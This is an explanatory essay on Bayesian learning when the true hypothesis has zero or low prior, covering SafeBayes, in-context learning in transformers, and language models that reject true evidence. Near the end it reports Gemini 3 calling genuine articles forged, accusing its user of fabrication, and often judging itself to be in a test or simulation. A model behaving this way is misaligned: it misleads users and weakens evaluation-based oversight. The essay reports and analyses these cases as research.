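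In the simplest version, the inputs are powers of a single number S between −1 and 1, so the models are polynomials of increasing degree. The true curve is the flat line Y = 0. Each data point independently has a 50% chance of being exactly (0, 0). Otherwise, S is random and Y is zero plus noise. The class is misspecified only because it has no hypothesis in which the noise varies with S. Its simplest model contains the flat line, and the prior gives that model more weight than any other.

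The points at (0, 0) lie exactly on the correct line, yet as data came in, the posterior moved to increasingly complex polynomials that predicted worse and worse. With 100 points, about half of them at (0, 0), the learner's curve was visibly wrong nearly everywhere except at zero. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at (0, 0), leaving about half the data, ordinary Bayesian learning did very well.

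The main experiments used independent random inputs, four of which affected Y, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Up to about 100 observations, the learner's average squared error was roughly three times that of the best model in the class, and it also overestimated the accuracy of its predictions. Recovery took much longer when the list was extended from 50 inputs to 100. When the noise really was constant, the learner did excellently and the longer list made no difference. Standard alternatives for choosing a model, including cross-validation, had severe problems with the same data.

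With a finite list of inputs, the learner eventually recovered. The results suggest that it never would with an infinite list, but Grünwald and van Ommen did not prove this for regression. In 2007, Grünwald and John Langford had proved that failure can be permanent in a more artificial classification problem. Neither result refutes Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem, which holds only under certain conditions. The 2017 journal version of the regression study shows that the standard theorems do not cover this model. Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way.

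### Hypercompression

The failure is consistent with the limit of ln(1/w) on a learner's extra log loss relative to any hypothesis in its class. With continuous parameters, this limit grows slowly as data accumulate, and the regression learner stayed within it. For the first 100 observations or so, its log loss was even lower than that of the best single hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a code based on forecasts with lower log loss compresses the data further.

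Each polynomial has the same noise variance everywhere, so even the best one has to compromise between the noisy points and the noiseless ones. By contrast, a mixture of many complex polynomials is much more certain at zero, where the curves nearly all agree, than away from zero, where they differ. This imitates the true pattern of noise. Cutting the variance at (0, 0) to a quarter doubles the probability density there, which reduces the log loss by 0.69 nats on every noiseless point. These gains outweigh the losses from having the wrong curve elsewhere.

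This is not a failure for someone who wants only a low log loss, and Grünwald and van Ommen recommend ordinary Bayesian updating in that case. It is a problem for anyone who wants to predict Y accurately, because the link between low log loss and low squared error holds for single hypotheses in the class but not for mixtures of them.

Hypercompression is also a sign that something is wrong. If the data come from a hypothesis drawn from the prior, the learner's probability for the data divided by that hypothesis's probability for the data averages at most 1. The chance that the learner's log-probability exceeds the hypothesis's by K nats or more is therefore at most e^(−K). After about 90 observations, the regression learner's margin was so large that its own assumptions gave it a probability below e⁻³⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

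### SafeBayes and slower learning

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

In log-odds, this multiplies every evidence weight by η. With η = 1 the rule is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner learns nothing. Statisticians call the result a tempered, fractional or power posterior. It can help in cases like the double-entry log, where recording every use twice squares the likelihood and setting η = 1/2 exactly undoes the squaring.

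Usually nobody knows the right η in advance, so their SafeBayes algorithm estimates it from the data. It tries a range of values, from 1 down to 1/256 in the main experiment. For each value, it goes through the data in order and calculates the expected log loss from predicting the next observation with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior. It then picks the η with the smallest total loss.

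A mixture of hypotheses can forecast better than any of its members, but this advantage disappears when forecasts use one hypothesis at a time. On a fair coin, an even mixture of the 20% and 80% hypotheses gives the correct probability of 50% and has an expected loss of 0.69 nats per flip, while a hypothesis drawn at random loses 0.92 on average. A persistent gap of this kind indicates that a mixture fits the data better than any single hypothesis in the class.

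In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose η of about 0.4 and predicted far better than ordinary Bayes. When the model was correct, SafeBayes was usually only slightly worse, and in one set of experiments it was even better. Choosing η by the usual Bayesian method, as the value that makes the data most probable, did not work, because that criterion favours the mixtures that cause the problem. Grünwald's 2012 convergence proof does not cover the regression models, because it assumes a limit on how strongly any observation can favour one hypothesis over another, and these models have no such limit.

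Slower learning is a disadvantage when the learner gives the truth a near-zero prior. At η = 0.4, the robot that gives "faulty" a prior of one in a million needs an average of 39 uses to reach even odds, instead of 16. Slower learning also can't give any probability to a hypothesis the learner has excluded. After 20 uses, the robot limited to rates of 0.001 and 0.01 would have odds of 38 to 1 for the higher rate, instead of 8,700 to 1, but its forecast for the next burst would still be about 1%.

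### Later work on generalised posteriors

More recent research narrows the case for tempering without overturning the regression result. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved that once a posterior has concentrated, the choice of learning rate makes almost no difference to its forecasts, even when the model is misspecified. They tested learning rates from 0.01 to 100 on 1,000 datasets simulated from a simple normal model, and performance was practically the same over a broad part of that range. Tempering could still help in small samples.

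These findings are consistent with the success of SafeBayes, despite the apparent conflict, because the proof assumes that the posterior concentrates, and Grünwald and van Ommen's problem arises when it does not. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) fits this explanation. If tempered and ordinary posteriors both converge, they converge on the same hypotheses, but a smaller exponent may satisfy the conditions for convergence when an exponent of 1 does not. Tempering is therefore best understood as a way to reach the pseudo-true hypothesis sooner or more reliably. McLatchie and colleagues add that it cannot make forecasts well calibrated if the pseudo-true hypothesis is badly calibrated.

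Choosing the learning rate remains difficult. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes that the available methods reflect different goals. One recent proposal was to compare the model's simulated data with the real data, but *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this check cannot distinguish between learning rates for the standard Gaussian linear model. Jewson also notes that a single learning rate generally cannot correct the uncertainty for every parameter.

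Another approach changes what the learner minimises. An ordinary posterior is the distribution that minimises the sum of its average log loss on the data and its KL divergence from the prior. Statisticians can replace the log loss with one less sensitive to outliers, which gives a generalised posterior. This change does not bring back an excluded hypothesis, because the KL divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives weight to a hypothesis with zero prior.

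*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (Frazier, Knoblauch and co-authors, 2025) goes further and judges a posterior by how well its mixture of hypotheses predicts. Such a posterior concentrates on the truth as usual if the class contains it, but otherwise it can settle on the best mixture and stay spread out however much data arrives. For the fair coin, the best mixture gives equal weight to the 20% and 80% hypotheses and forecasts heads at exactly 50%, so the learner would no longer swing between the two. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) offers an approximation that makes these posteriors easier to compute.

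Mixtures help only if the truth lies between the hypotheses in the class. For example, a mixture of hypotheses with burst rates of 0.1% and 1% cannot forecast more than a 1% chance of a burst. Jewson observes that very flexible models can also be misspecified, so a larger class reduces this problem but does not rule it out.

### Certain of success

A misspecified learner still expects to find the truth. Gelman and Shalizi point out that, by Doob's theorem, it gives zero probability to any data that would prevent this. The robot with two burst rates is certain that the long-run frequency of bursts will be either 0.001 or 0.01, and that it will learn which. If the valve actually bursts on one use in five, the robot is wrong with probability one.

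The philosopher Gordon Belot argued in 2013 that this arrogance affects Bayesian learners in general, even those with well-chosen priors. *Pride and Probability* (Zaffora Blando, 2024) sets out his argument. A learner is open-minded about the hypothesis that the valve will burst only finitely many times if, whatever it has seen so far, some further observations would bring its probability for the hypothesis to at least a half and others would bring it below a half. After any finite record, the observations could continue in a way that moves this learner's probability back and forth across a half forever, so that it never converges to 0 or 1.

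Belot shows that these failures are "typical" in the topological sense. A set of sequences is typical if it contains every sequence that meets all the requirements on some countable list, where any finite record can be extended in a way that guarantees any given requirement. Yet by Doob's theorem, the learner must give the set of failures a probability of zero. Belot objects that the theory does not let Bayesian learners admit "any chance that they will be fooled".

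One reply is that topological typicality has no bearing on what anyone should expect. Simon Huttegger argues that topology and probability are separate theories, and that there is no general principle by which one should constrain the other. Coin tossing supports this reply. The frequency of heads for a fair coin settles at one half with probability 1, but the sequences where this happens are topologically atypical. On a typical sequence, the frequency comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. Few people would call a learner arrogant for expecting a fair coin's frequency to settle instead.

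Other replies change the theory. Adam Elga, and later Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, drop countable additivity, the rule that for an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Without it, Doob's theorem can fail, and a learner can give positive probability to its own failure. Brian Weatherson suggests replacing the single prior with a set of priors.

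Gong and colleagues object that the modesty gained by dropping countable additivity can be empty. In Elga's example, and in a large class of Nielsen and Stewart's, the learner becomes certain of an answer whatever happens, and it has no way to tell when that answer is false. It may have initially assigned a 30% chance to being misled, but once it is certain, it makes the same decisions as a learner that assigned this no chance. The objection seems good, at least for an agent that has to act.

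Zaffora Blando keeps the standard theory and asks how many questions Belot's argument affects. If a finite number of observations settles the question, or if the learner is measuring a quantity ever more precisely, then a prior that gives positive probability to every finite record leads to the truth on every sequence. Such a prior can fail on more complicated questions about the infinite future, such as whether the bursts will ever stop.

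Gelman and Shalizi's version of the charge is more worrying in practice because it doesn't depend on strange infinite sequences, and a steady burst rate of one in five is enough. They compare the situation to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one party relies on another whose interests may differ. The agent is the Bayesian program, which assigns probability one to the claim that one of its hypotheses is exactly true. The principal is the statistician, who knows this certainty is unwarranted and has to check the program's predictions against the data using methods other than Bayes' rule.

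## Does a neural network have a prior?

A Bayesian program has a prior because somebody wrote one down. Nobody writes a probability for "faulty" into a neural network, which starts with random parameters and adjusts them to fit its training data. The argument for applying the theory to networks anyway runs as follows:

1. If the training data come from a mixture of tasks, the predictor with the lowest average loss is the Bayesian one that uses this mixture as its prior.
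2. Training brings a network close to the lowest loss, so the network behaves as if the mixture were its prior.
3. A task outside the mixture has a prior of zero, so no number of examples will teach it to the network.

Learning here means in-context learning, in which a trained model adapts to examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. For a network that forecasts valve bursts, each valve is a task, and the prompt is that valve's record so far. The supposed prior is over valves, not over the network's parameters. A task is out of support if it had zero probability in training.

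### Why training favours the Bayesian predictor

The first claim is a theorem. Let B be the Bayesian predictor for the mixture and Q any other predictor. Averaged over the training distribution,

loss of Q = loss of B + average of D(B‖Q)

Any predictor whose forecasts differ from B's therefore has a higher loss. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, point out that this holds for any architecture. A network trained on many valves would thus minimise its loss by making the same forecasts as the valve robot. The theorem does not establish whether training reaches that minimum in practice.

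Xie, Liang and colleagues introduced the Bayesian account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They modelled each training document as generated from a hidden concept, such as the usual layout of a short biography, that determines what tends to come next. A model that predicts such documents well must infer the concept from the words so far. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, the model infers the concept in the same way and completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

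They proved that these predictions become optimal as examples accumulate if the prompt's concept is distinct enough from the others and belongs to the training family. The second condition is the same grain-of-truth requirement. In their experiments, transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained on five artificial concepts grew more accurate with more examples, but in-context learning failed when the prompts came from five new concepts.

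### How closely networks follow it

Small transformers can closely match the Bayesian predictor. In one test by Agarwal and colleagues, each prompt revealed a one-to-one mapping between 20 symbols, one pair at a time. Training covered only 100,000 of the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings, so memorising them would not help. The correct forecast divides the probability evenly among the outputs not yet used. On this and a second task, the transformers' uncertainty was within 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ bits of the exact value. Plain feed-forward networks of similar size were far less accurate.

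Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split a model's error into its distance from the Bayesian predictor and the uncertainty that even the Bayesian predictor has. For a simplified transformer, they proved that the distance shrinks as the training prompts become longer and more numerous. Their bound on the remaining uncertainty includes a term proportional to

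((1 − α)/α) × exp(−Dk/2)

where α is the share of training tasks that are of the right type, k is the number of examples in the prompt, and D is the smallest average evidence per example against a wrong type. For small α, this term falls to 1 after about 2 ln(1/α)/D examples, which is the earlier price of a small prior weight with an extra factor of two. At α = 0 the term is infinite. The theorems assume that test tasks come from the training mixture, so they do not cover a network facing anything else.

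Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested networks outside the training family. They trained transformers on sequences drawn from 64 labels, each standing for a pair of symbols. The two symbols in each pair changed independently. They then shuffled the labels, which removed the independence. A Bayesian predictor that considers only independent pairs can never recover it, so that predictor should keep losing bits however long the sequence is. For one setting, they calculated a permanent loss of 2.237 bits per label. After 1,024 labels, the exact Bayesian predictor was losing 2.299 bits per label and the transformer 2.309.

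This is good evidence for the third claim in the argument, since the transformer's loss almost exactly matched that of a misspecified Bayesian learner. Feder and Urbanke caution that matching losses do not show that the network calculates a posterior internally, and their largest network had only 26 million parameters. Size also affected which Bayesian predictor the network resembled. When the pairing of symbols was hidden and changed with every sequence, two-layer transformers did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs, while eight-layer transformers with more training came close to the one that uses them.

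Most of this work uses artificial tasks because their exact answers are known. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large language models, for which nobody knows the true mixture of training tasks.

### From a few tasks to many

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports a case where the second claim fails. Each task was a set of eight weights, and each prompt gave up to 16 example inputs, each paired with its weighted sum plus noise. The researchers varied the number of different tasks in training and compared the transformer with two exact Bayesian predictors. One had a prior over only the training tasks. The other had a Gaussian prior over all possible weights, which makes it equivalent to ridge regression,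 a standard method that fits a linear function while keeping the weights small.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the predictor with the list. It did very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones, as if no other tasks existed. With more tasks it began to behave less like that predictor, and somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks its behaviour changed qualitatively. Above that threshold, further training on the same tasks made the transformer more like ridge regression, and it solved new tasks almost optimally.

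The training data still contained a finite list of tasks, and the predictor that used that list still had the lowest possible training loss. The transformer could handle new tasks only because it did not reach that minimum. The threshold also depended on choices unrelated to the data. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered it, and in a small model extra layers raised it.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the change as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treat the trained network as a weighted average of a memorising predictor, whose prior is the list of training tasks, and a generalising predictor, whose prior is the distribution those tasks came from. Memorising gives a lower training loss, but a long list is complex to represent, and networks tend to learn simpler solutions first. This model, with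 three fitted parameters, predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training in three kinds of task.

On this account, there is a prior over strategies as well as over tasks, and training updates it. Networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks first generalised, then switched to memorising and lost the ability to handle new tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues predict that the time before this switch grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. The networks above the 2023 threshold might also have switched eventually, although Raventós and colleagues saw no sign of it when they trained a smaller model four times as long.

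### Tasks outside the cap

In those regression experiments, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, and many lay between tasks the network had seen. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, excluded a whole region of tasks from training. Their tasks were linear regressions with ten weights, scaled so that each task was a point on the unit sphere in ten dimensions. They drew training tasks only from the cap of points within an angle φ of a fixed direction, so at φ = 180° the cap covered the entire sphere.

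They trained twelve transformers, with φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. Each prompt contained 50 examples. They then tested every transformer on tasks from narrow bands at increasing angles from the centre of the cap, including the region opposite it.

A Bayesian predictor with the training prior gives zero probability to every task outside the cap. With noisy data, it converges on the pseudo-true hypothesis, the point in the cap nearest to the true task. Without noise, the examples soon contradict every task in the cap and Bayes' rule gives 0/0, so Goddard and colleagues use the nearest point as the best that such a predictor could do. Predicting from a point at an angle θ from the true task gives a mean squared error of 2 − 2 cos θ, compared with 1 for always answering zero.

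| Cap angle φ | Share of the sphere in the cap | Error of the nearest point in the cap, for a task at 175° | Transformer outside the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45° | 0.7% | 3.29 | Poor, with some generalisation |
| 90° | 50% | 1.83 | Poor, with some generalisation |
| 120° | 94% | 0.85 | Good everywhere if there is no noise |
| 135° | 99.3% | 0.47 | Good everywhere, even with noise |

Transformers trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Those trained on wider caps did about equally well on every part of the sphere, including the part left out of training. With a noise variance of 0.25, the threshold was about 135°. A network can therefore beat the Bayesian predictor implied by its training data, and Goddard and colleagues attribute this directly to the network's failure to fit that predictor.

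In ten dimensions, a 120° cap leaves out only 6% of the sphere, as the table shows, which makes the result look less impressive. But the change also came at around 120° in three dimensions, where such a cap leaves out a quarter of the sphere. Varying the depth from two layers to ten did not change this angle. In a further 480 networks, those trained on few tasks memorised them. The others generalised either within the cap only or over the whole sphere, depending on both the number of tasks and the width of the cap.

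With only a few examples, networks trained on narrow caps predicted better inside the cap than ordinary least squares, which assumes nothing about the weights in advance. Transformers trained on caps above 120° performed much like least squares. They lost the advantage of a strong prior but could learn tasks that such a prior would have excluded.

Similar changes appeared at about 135° in a classification problem. In regressions with a small nonlinear network, they appeared at 60° or 135°, depending on how the researchers drew the network's parameters. But within each experiment, the new tasks differed from the training tasks only in their parameters. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) suggests that apparent success outside the training distribution may occur when the new task fits structures that were present in training.

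Transformers have failed under other kinds of change. Goddard and colleagues cite experiments in which the inputs came from a new distribution, the relation between inputs and outputs changed, or the new weights were at right angles to all those in training. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes failures under changed prompts as evidence that transformers do not actually perform least squares, and concludes that the theory of in-context learning is still unsettled. So good results over the whole sphere do not show that a network has learned a method that works on every regression.

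### Composed tasks and unfamiliar instructions

The third claim also assumes that a network must recognise a task as a whole. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) considers tasks that can be broken into subtasks. The Bayesian predictor can never select a task that had zero probability in training. But if its subtasks were all in the training mixture, a model can carry them out one at a time.

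The guarantee holds only if someone supplies the plan, the examples identify every subtask, and the real model stays close to the Bayesian predictor at each step. The theory does not cover how a model would find the plan. The bound on the final error is the sum of the errors at the individual steps, so a large error at one step can make the bound too loose to be useful.

An experiment tested two plans for getting Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, to do seven-digit addition. The first used six-digit addition and other simple operations on which the model had extra training. The second included seven-digit additions among its steps, and did worse than asking for the answer directly. The probability of the correct output was steadier from step to step with the first plan, but the extra training makes the comparison uneven.

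Tong and colleagues also study familiar tasks with unfamiliar instructions. In Indian English, "please revert" can mean "please reply", but if a model is trained largely on code, its training data may use "revert" only to mean "undo". If the instruction never accompanied the intended task in training, its likelihood under that task is zero. Strict updating then rules out the right task as soon as the model receives the instruction, provided some other task gives the instruction a nonzero likelihood. This is an instance of the problem described earlier, in which a hypothesis has the wrong likelihood.

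A real network represents words as vectors and calculates an output for any instruction. Tong and colleagues therefore assume that the evidence from a familiar instruction changes smoothly along a path to the unfamiliar one, and stays finite. In simplified form, the error after N examples is then proportional to

exp(−αN + Ld)

Here α is the evidence per example for the intended task, no longer the share of training tasks. The distance between the two instructions is d, and L measures how sharply the evidence changes along the path. The examples outweigh the instruction once N exceeds Ld/α.

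This works if the task was in the training mixture, the same instruction applies throughout, the real model stays close to the extended Bayesian predictor, and the examples distinguish the task from the alternatives. For example, "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" would not distinguish naming a country's capital from naming its largest city. If every example comes with a different unfamiliar instruction, the misleading evidence accumulates too, and there is no general guarantee that the examples will outweigh it.

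A test with the language model Qwen3-235B-A22B fits this distinction. Its prompts contained up to 50 examples of addition written with the wrong symbol. When the symbol was always ×, the model's probabilities for the correct digits stabilized as examples accumulated. When the symbol varied between ×, / and −, they kept fluctuating. Nobody knows whether using these symbols for addition had exactly zero probability in the model's training data, so the test concerns unfamiliar notation more than true exclusion.

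### What the training loss leaves open

The average training loss weights each prompt by how often it occurs, so prompts with zero probability contribute nothing. Two networks that agree on every possible training prompt therefore have the same loss, even if they disagree on all other prompts, and more data from the same distribution cannot distinguish them. As Tong and colleagues note, minimising the loss does not determine what a predictor does on prompts with zero probability. That depends on the architecture, the initial parameters and the training method.

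Training constrains a network's predictions almost as little when a prompt is very rare. Suppose a network trains on a million records of 20 uses each, all from sound valves. About one record will contain three bursts. After those bursts, the Bayesian predictor for these data would still put the chance of a burst on the next use at 1 in 1,000, because it has excluded the hypothesis that the valve is faulty. A network might instead have learned that recent events tend to recur, and forecast 15%. The difference would barely affect its training loss, but it could matter a great deal for the safety of someone near the valve.

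The same reasoning applies to the caps. With noise, a task inside the cap could in principle produce any prompt, so the training loss favours staying inside the cap. But when the true task is at 175°, a typical 50-example prompt is about 10²⁰ times less probable under even the nearest task in a 135° cap than under the true task. Goddard and colleagues trained each network on only about 7.4 million prompts.

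### Prior, near-zero and excluded

In controlled experiments, the training data literally has a prior, because the researchers chose how often each task occurred. For the trained network, "prior" describes its behaviour. That description was accurate in Feder and Urbanke's tests but wrong for networks trained on very many regression tasks or wide caps. Switching to a broader prior, such as the Gaussian one behind ridge regression, can often make the description accurate again. But a prior chosen to fit a network's known behaviour explains little until it predicts the result of a new test.

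"Near-zero" also works as a description. A network that has learned a rare type of task should need more examples to recognise it, roughly in proportion to ln(1/α). But it may not have learned the type at all. Tong and colleagues point out that a pairing of instruction and task can be so rare in a finite training set that it is effectively unsupported. The sharp Bayesian distinction between zero and near-zero therefore does not hold for trained networks. A small positive frequency can act like zero, while tasks with a frequency of exactly zero were learnable from examples when the cap was wide enough.

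"Excluded" is literally true of the ideal predictor for the training mixture, because no prompt can raise a prior of zero. If a task never appeared in a network's training data, there is reason to suspect that examples in the prompt will not help, but this is not proof. Examples helped little in networks trained on a few dozen regressions or on narrow caps. Further training on the missing tasks may still add them.

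## Language models that reject what is true

A language model's training data contains nothing written after its cutoff, so recent events are a good place to look for the effects of a low prior. Several models have treated the current year as fictional and real news as forged. A low prior could explain these replies, but so could habits from fine-tuning, the wording of the prompt or a misreading of the evidence.

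### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model and told it the date. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model's training data went no further than 2024, and it would not accept that the year was 2025. In Karpathy's account, reproduced in *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, he gave the model articles and images, and it called all of them fake. It accused him of using generative AI, argued that real Wikipedia entries were machine-generated, and cited tiny details in image-search thumbnails as "dead giveaways".

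Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the model's Google Search tool. When he turned it on, the model searched the web, reversed its position and apologised. It confirmed headlines that had not persuaded it when Karpathy showed them to it, including one about a delay to the game Grand Theft Auto VI.

Karpathy suspected that he had an early version with a stale system prompt (the instructions an operator places before a conversation). An old date in the prompt could explain the episode without involving priors, but it can't explain what happened to Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI. Her system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, yet the summary of Gemini 3's reasoning described the date as fictional. The model edited her nonfiction as a story set in an imagined future, and its reasoning included doubts that OpenAI's GPT-5 was a real model. None of this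 was apparent from the edits.

Blair also reported that the model often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment above 99%, and that web searches often increased its suspicion. During a casual coding task, it put the chance that it was being evaluated at 10% to 65%, which matters to anyone who relies on evaluations for oversight. She guessed that Google had trained the model on too many evaluations with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that this gave it too high a prior on being tested. Another user found that the model doubted the date in a substantial fraction of coding sessions, and sometimes doubted the results of web searches too. All of these people wrote because something odd had happened, so their reports are weak evidence of how common it was.

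Gemini 2.5 had behaved similarly months before. In *Time craziness from the past*, a user reported that in March 2025 it called a phone screenshot of the date "hypothetical". In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, from April 2025, the model attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty clock on the user's machine. The problem continued after Gemini 3 launched. In January 2026, a user of Google's AI Studio complained in *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future* that the model treated a log dated 2026 as evidence of a bug.

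*gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview ignores system prompt constraints* describes a related fault in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a later and smaller model. A user wanted the model to tidy up voice transcripts, but it kept changing "Claude Sonnet 5" to "Claude Sonnet 3.5". Instructions in capital letters not to change version numbers worked about one time in three.

As a remedy, Google's *Prompt design strategies* advises developers using Gemini 3 Flash to add "Remember it is 2026 this year" to the prompt and to state that the model's knowledge cutoff is January 2025. The cutoff statement may be the more useful of the two because it makes explicit a possibility that the model underweights, that the present can be later than anything in its training data.

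### How a suspicion of forgery can grow

A model that assigns a low prior to the truth can treat genuine evidence as forged. Suppose a model initially assigns 99% probability to today being an ordinary day in 2024, 0.9% to someone showing it forged articles from the future, and 0.1% to the date really being past its training data. It then sees a genuine article dated November 2025, which rules out the ordinary day. If the article is equally probable under the other two hypotheses, the probability of forgery rises from 0.9% to 90%, and the probability of the late date rises from 0.1% to 10%.

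From here on, the result depends on how the model reads each further article.

| How probable the model considers each new article | Probability of forgery after 5 more articles | After 10 more articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twice as probable if forged | 99.7% | 99.99% |
| Equally probable either way | 90% | 90% |
| Half as probable if forged | 22% | 0.9% |

True evidence backfires only if the model has a wrong likelihood, not just a low prior on the late date. The astronomers who counted the lack of an observed shift in the stars against Copernicus had a wrong likelihood too. A model in the top row treats surprising news as more typical of a forger than of the real world. Karpathy's exchange looks like an example, because the model cited ordinary details of genuine thumbnails as signs of forgery.

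Gemini 2.5 made a similar mistake in *Gemini 2.5 Web browsing cutoff of June 20, 2024?*. It could not open links from 2025, and gave this as one reason for concluding that the date was 20 June 2024. But if its browsing tool could not reach newer pages, the links would have failed whatever the date was.

Even a model that reads articles sensibly should not treat ten articles from one user as independent evidence, because somebody who forges one may well forge ten. The bottom row of the table is therefore optimistic. A search the model runs itself is better evidence, because the user can't easily forge the results. Suppose the results have a 99% chance of showing 2025 if the date is real, and a 1% chance if the user is lying. After five articles, the odds in the top row are 288 to 1 in favour of forgery. One search would reduce them to about 3 to 1, and a second independent search would bring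 them to about 34 to 1 against forgery.

That calculation fails if the model treats its whole environment, including the search tool, as possibly simulated. A search in a simulated 2025 would return the same results as one in the real 2025, just as a broken sensor and a faulty valve produced the same reports. This would explain why searching settled the matter in Karpathy's case but not in Blair's.

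### Where the date confusion comes from

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports the most informative test of the low-prior explanation. It measured "date confusion" with 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026. An automated rater counted how often the model's reasoning or answer expressed doubt that the year was 2026.

The researchers started with Gemini 3 Flash after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. They then applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. They trained each version on the same 10,000 prompts, taken from the training data of an open model called Olmo, and varied only the source of the responses. Date confusion persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when they came from Olmo's original data, which other models had written.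 The contrast was the same with the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

All these versions of Gemini 3 Flash had the same pretraining, so a lack of text from 2026 cannot be the whole explanation. The experiment does not rule out that fine-tuning on Gemini's responses lowered the student's prior on a late date, by teaching it that such dates usually belong to fiction. But if those responses caused the low prior, developers could avoid it without giving the model any newer data.

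Google DeepMind then identified the 734 prompts where either Gemini's response or the one in the Olmo data mentioned a date. Gemini's responses to these prompts alone were enough to produce date confusion, and replacing only these with the Olmo responses removed it. Deleting the 734 prompts had almost no effect on the confusion. Apparently the remaining Gemini responses are also enough to produce it, although the researchers don't know how. Filtering out bad examples is therefore not enough, and a developer who wants to correct this behaviour seems to need examples of a model handling a late date well.

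Earlier work by the same Google DeepMind team provides some evidence against Blair's guess about reinforcement learning. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received only pretraining and SFT. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly across the safety tests, including a measure of how often a model showed awareness of being in an evaluation. This evidence is not decisive, because Gemini 3 Pro was not among the models tested, and reinforcement learning could have shaped an earlier model whose responses later went into the fine-tuning data.

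Models other than Gemini also have this problem. A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's post ran quick tests on two of Google's open Gemma models and one model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The Gemma models showed disbelief about dates, but not much more than the Qwen model did.

### Fact-checkers and accurate evidence

In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured how often seven language models reject true evidence. They first asked each model several times, without evidence, whether a claim was true, and counted the model as confident if it always gave the same verdict. Then they showed it accurate or deliberately altered evidence and asked again.

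| Model | Confidently wrong, then corrected by accurate evidence | Confidently right, then misled by false evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 43% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31% | 70% |

Every model kept most of its confident errors when given accurate evidence. Most models were at least as easy to mislead as to correct, and only DeepSeek-V3 was clearly easier to correct. Overweighting the prior cannot alone explain this pattern, because it would also make a model resist false evidence.

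The strength of the prior matters in some cases. Accurate evidence corrected 67% of the errors DeepSeek-V3 made when unsure and 41% of those it made when confident. But under false evidence, Qwen3-32B kept 61% of its unsure correct answers and only 51% of its confident ones, the opposite of what a stronger prior should produce. Qwen3-32B was unsure and correct on only about 3% of claims, so this comparison is less reliable. These models are also fairly old or small, and Sun and colleagues found that larger models within a family weighed evidence better.

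A second part of the study used 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025. The events all came after the models' training data, and the models got every claim wrong without help. Models generally accepted new information more readily when their knowledge was missing or outdated than when they were confidently wrong. So models do not usually reject news from after their cutoff, which fits the evidence that Gemini's disbelief about dates had a more specific cause than missing data.

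*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on real claims from several fields, including reports of events. It scored their verdicts with a correlation that is 1 for perfect judgment and 0 for guessing. On the event claims, five of the seven scored between −0.08 and 0.04, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 0.26. Models answered "unknown" on 15% to 36% of these claims, compared with 3% to 5% for settled knowledge, which is reasonable for news a model has never seen. The low scores do not show that models mistake true reports for false ones, because the correlation also penalises believing false reports. The models also did poorly on settled knowledge, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.24.

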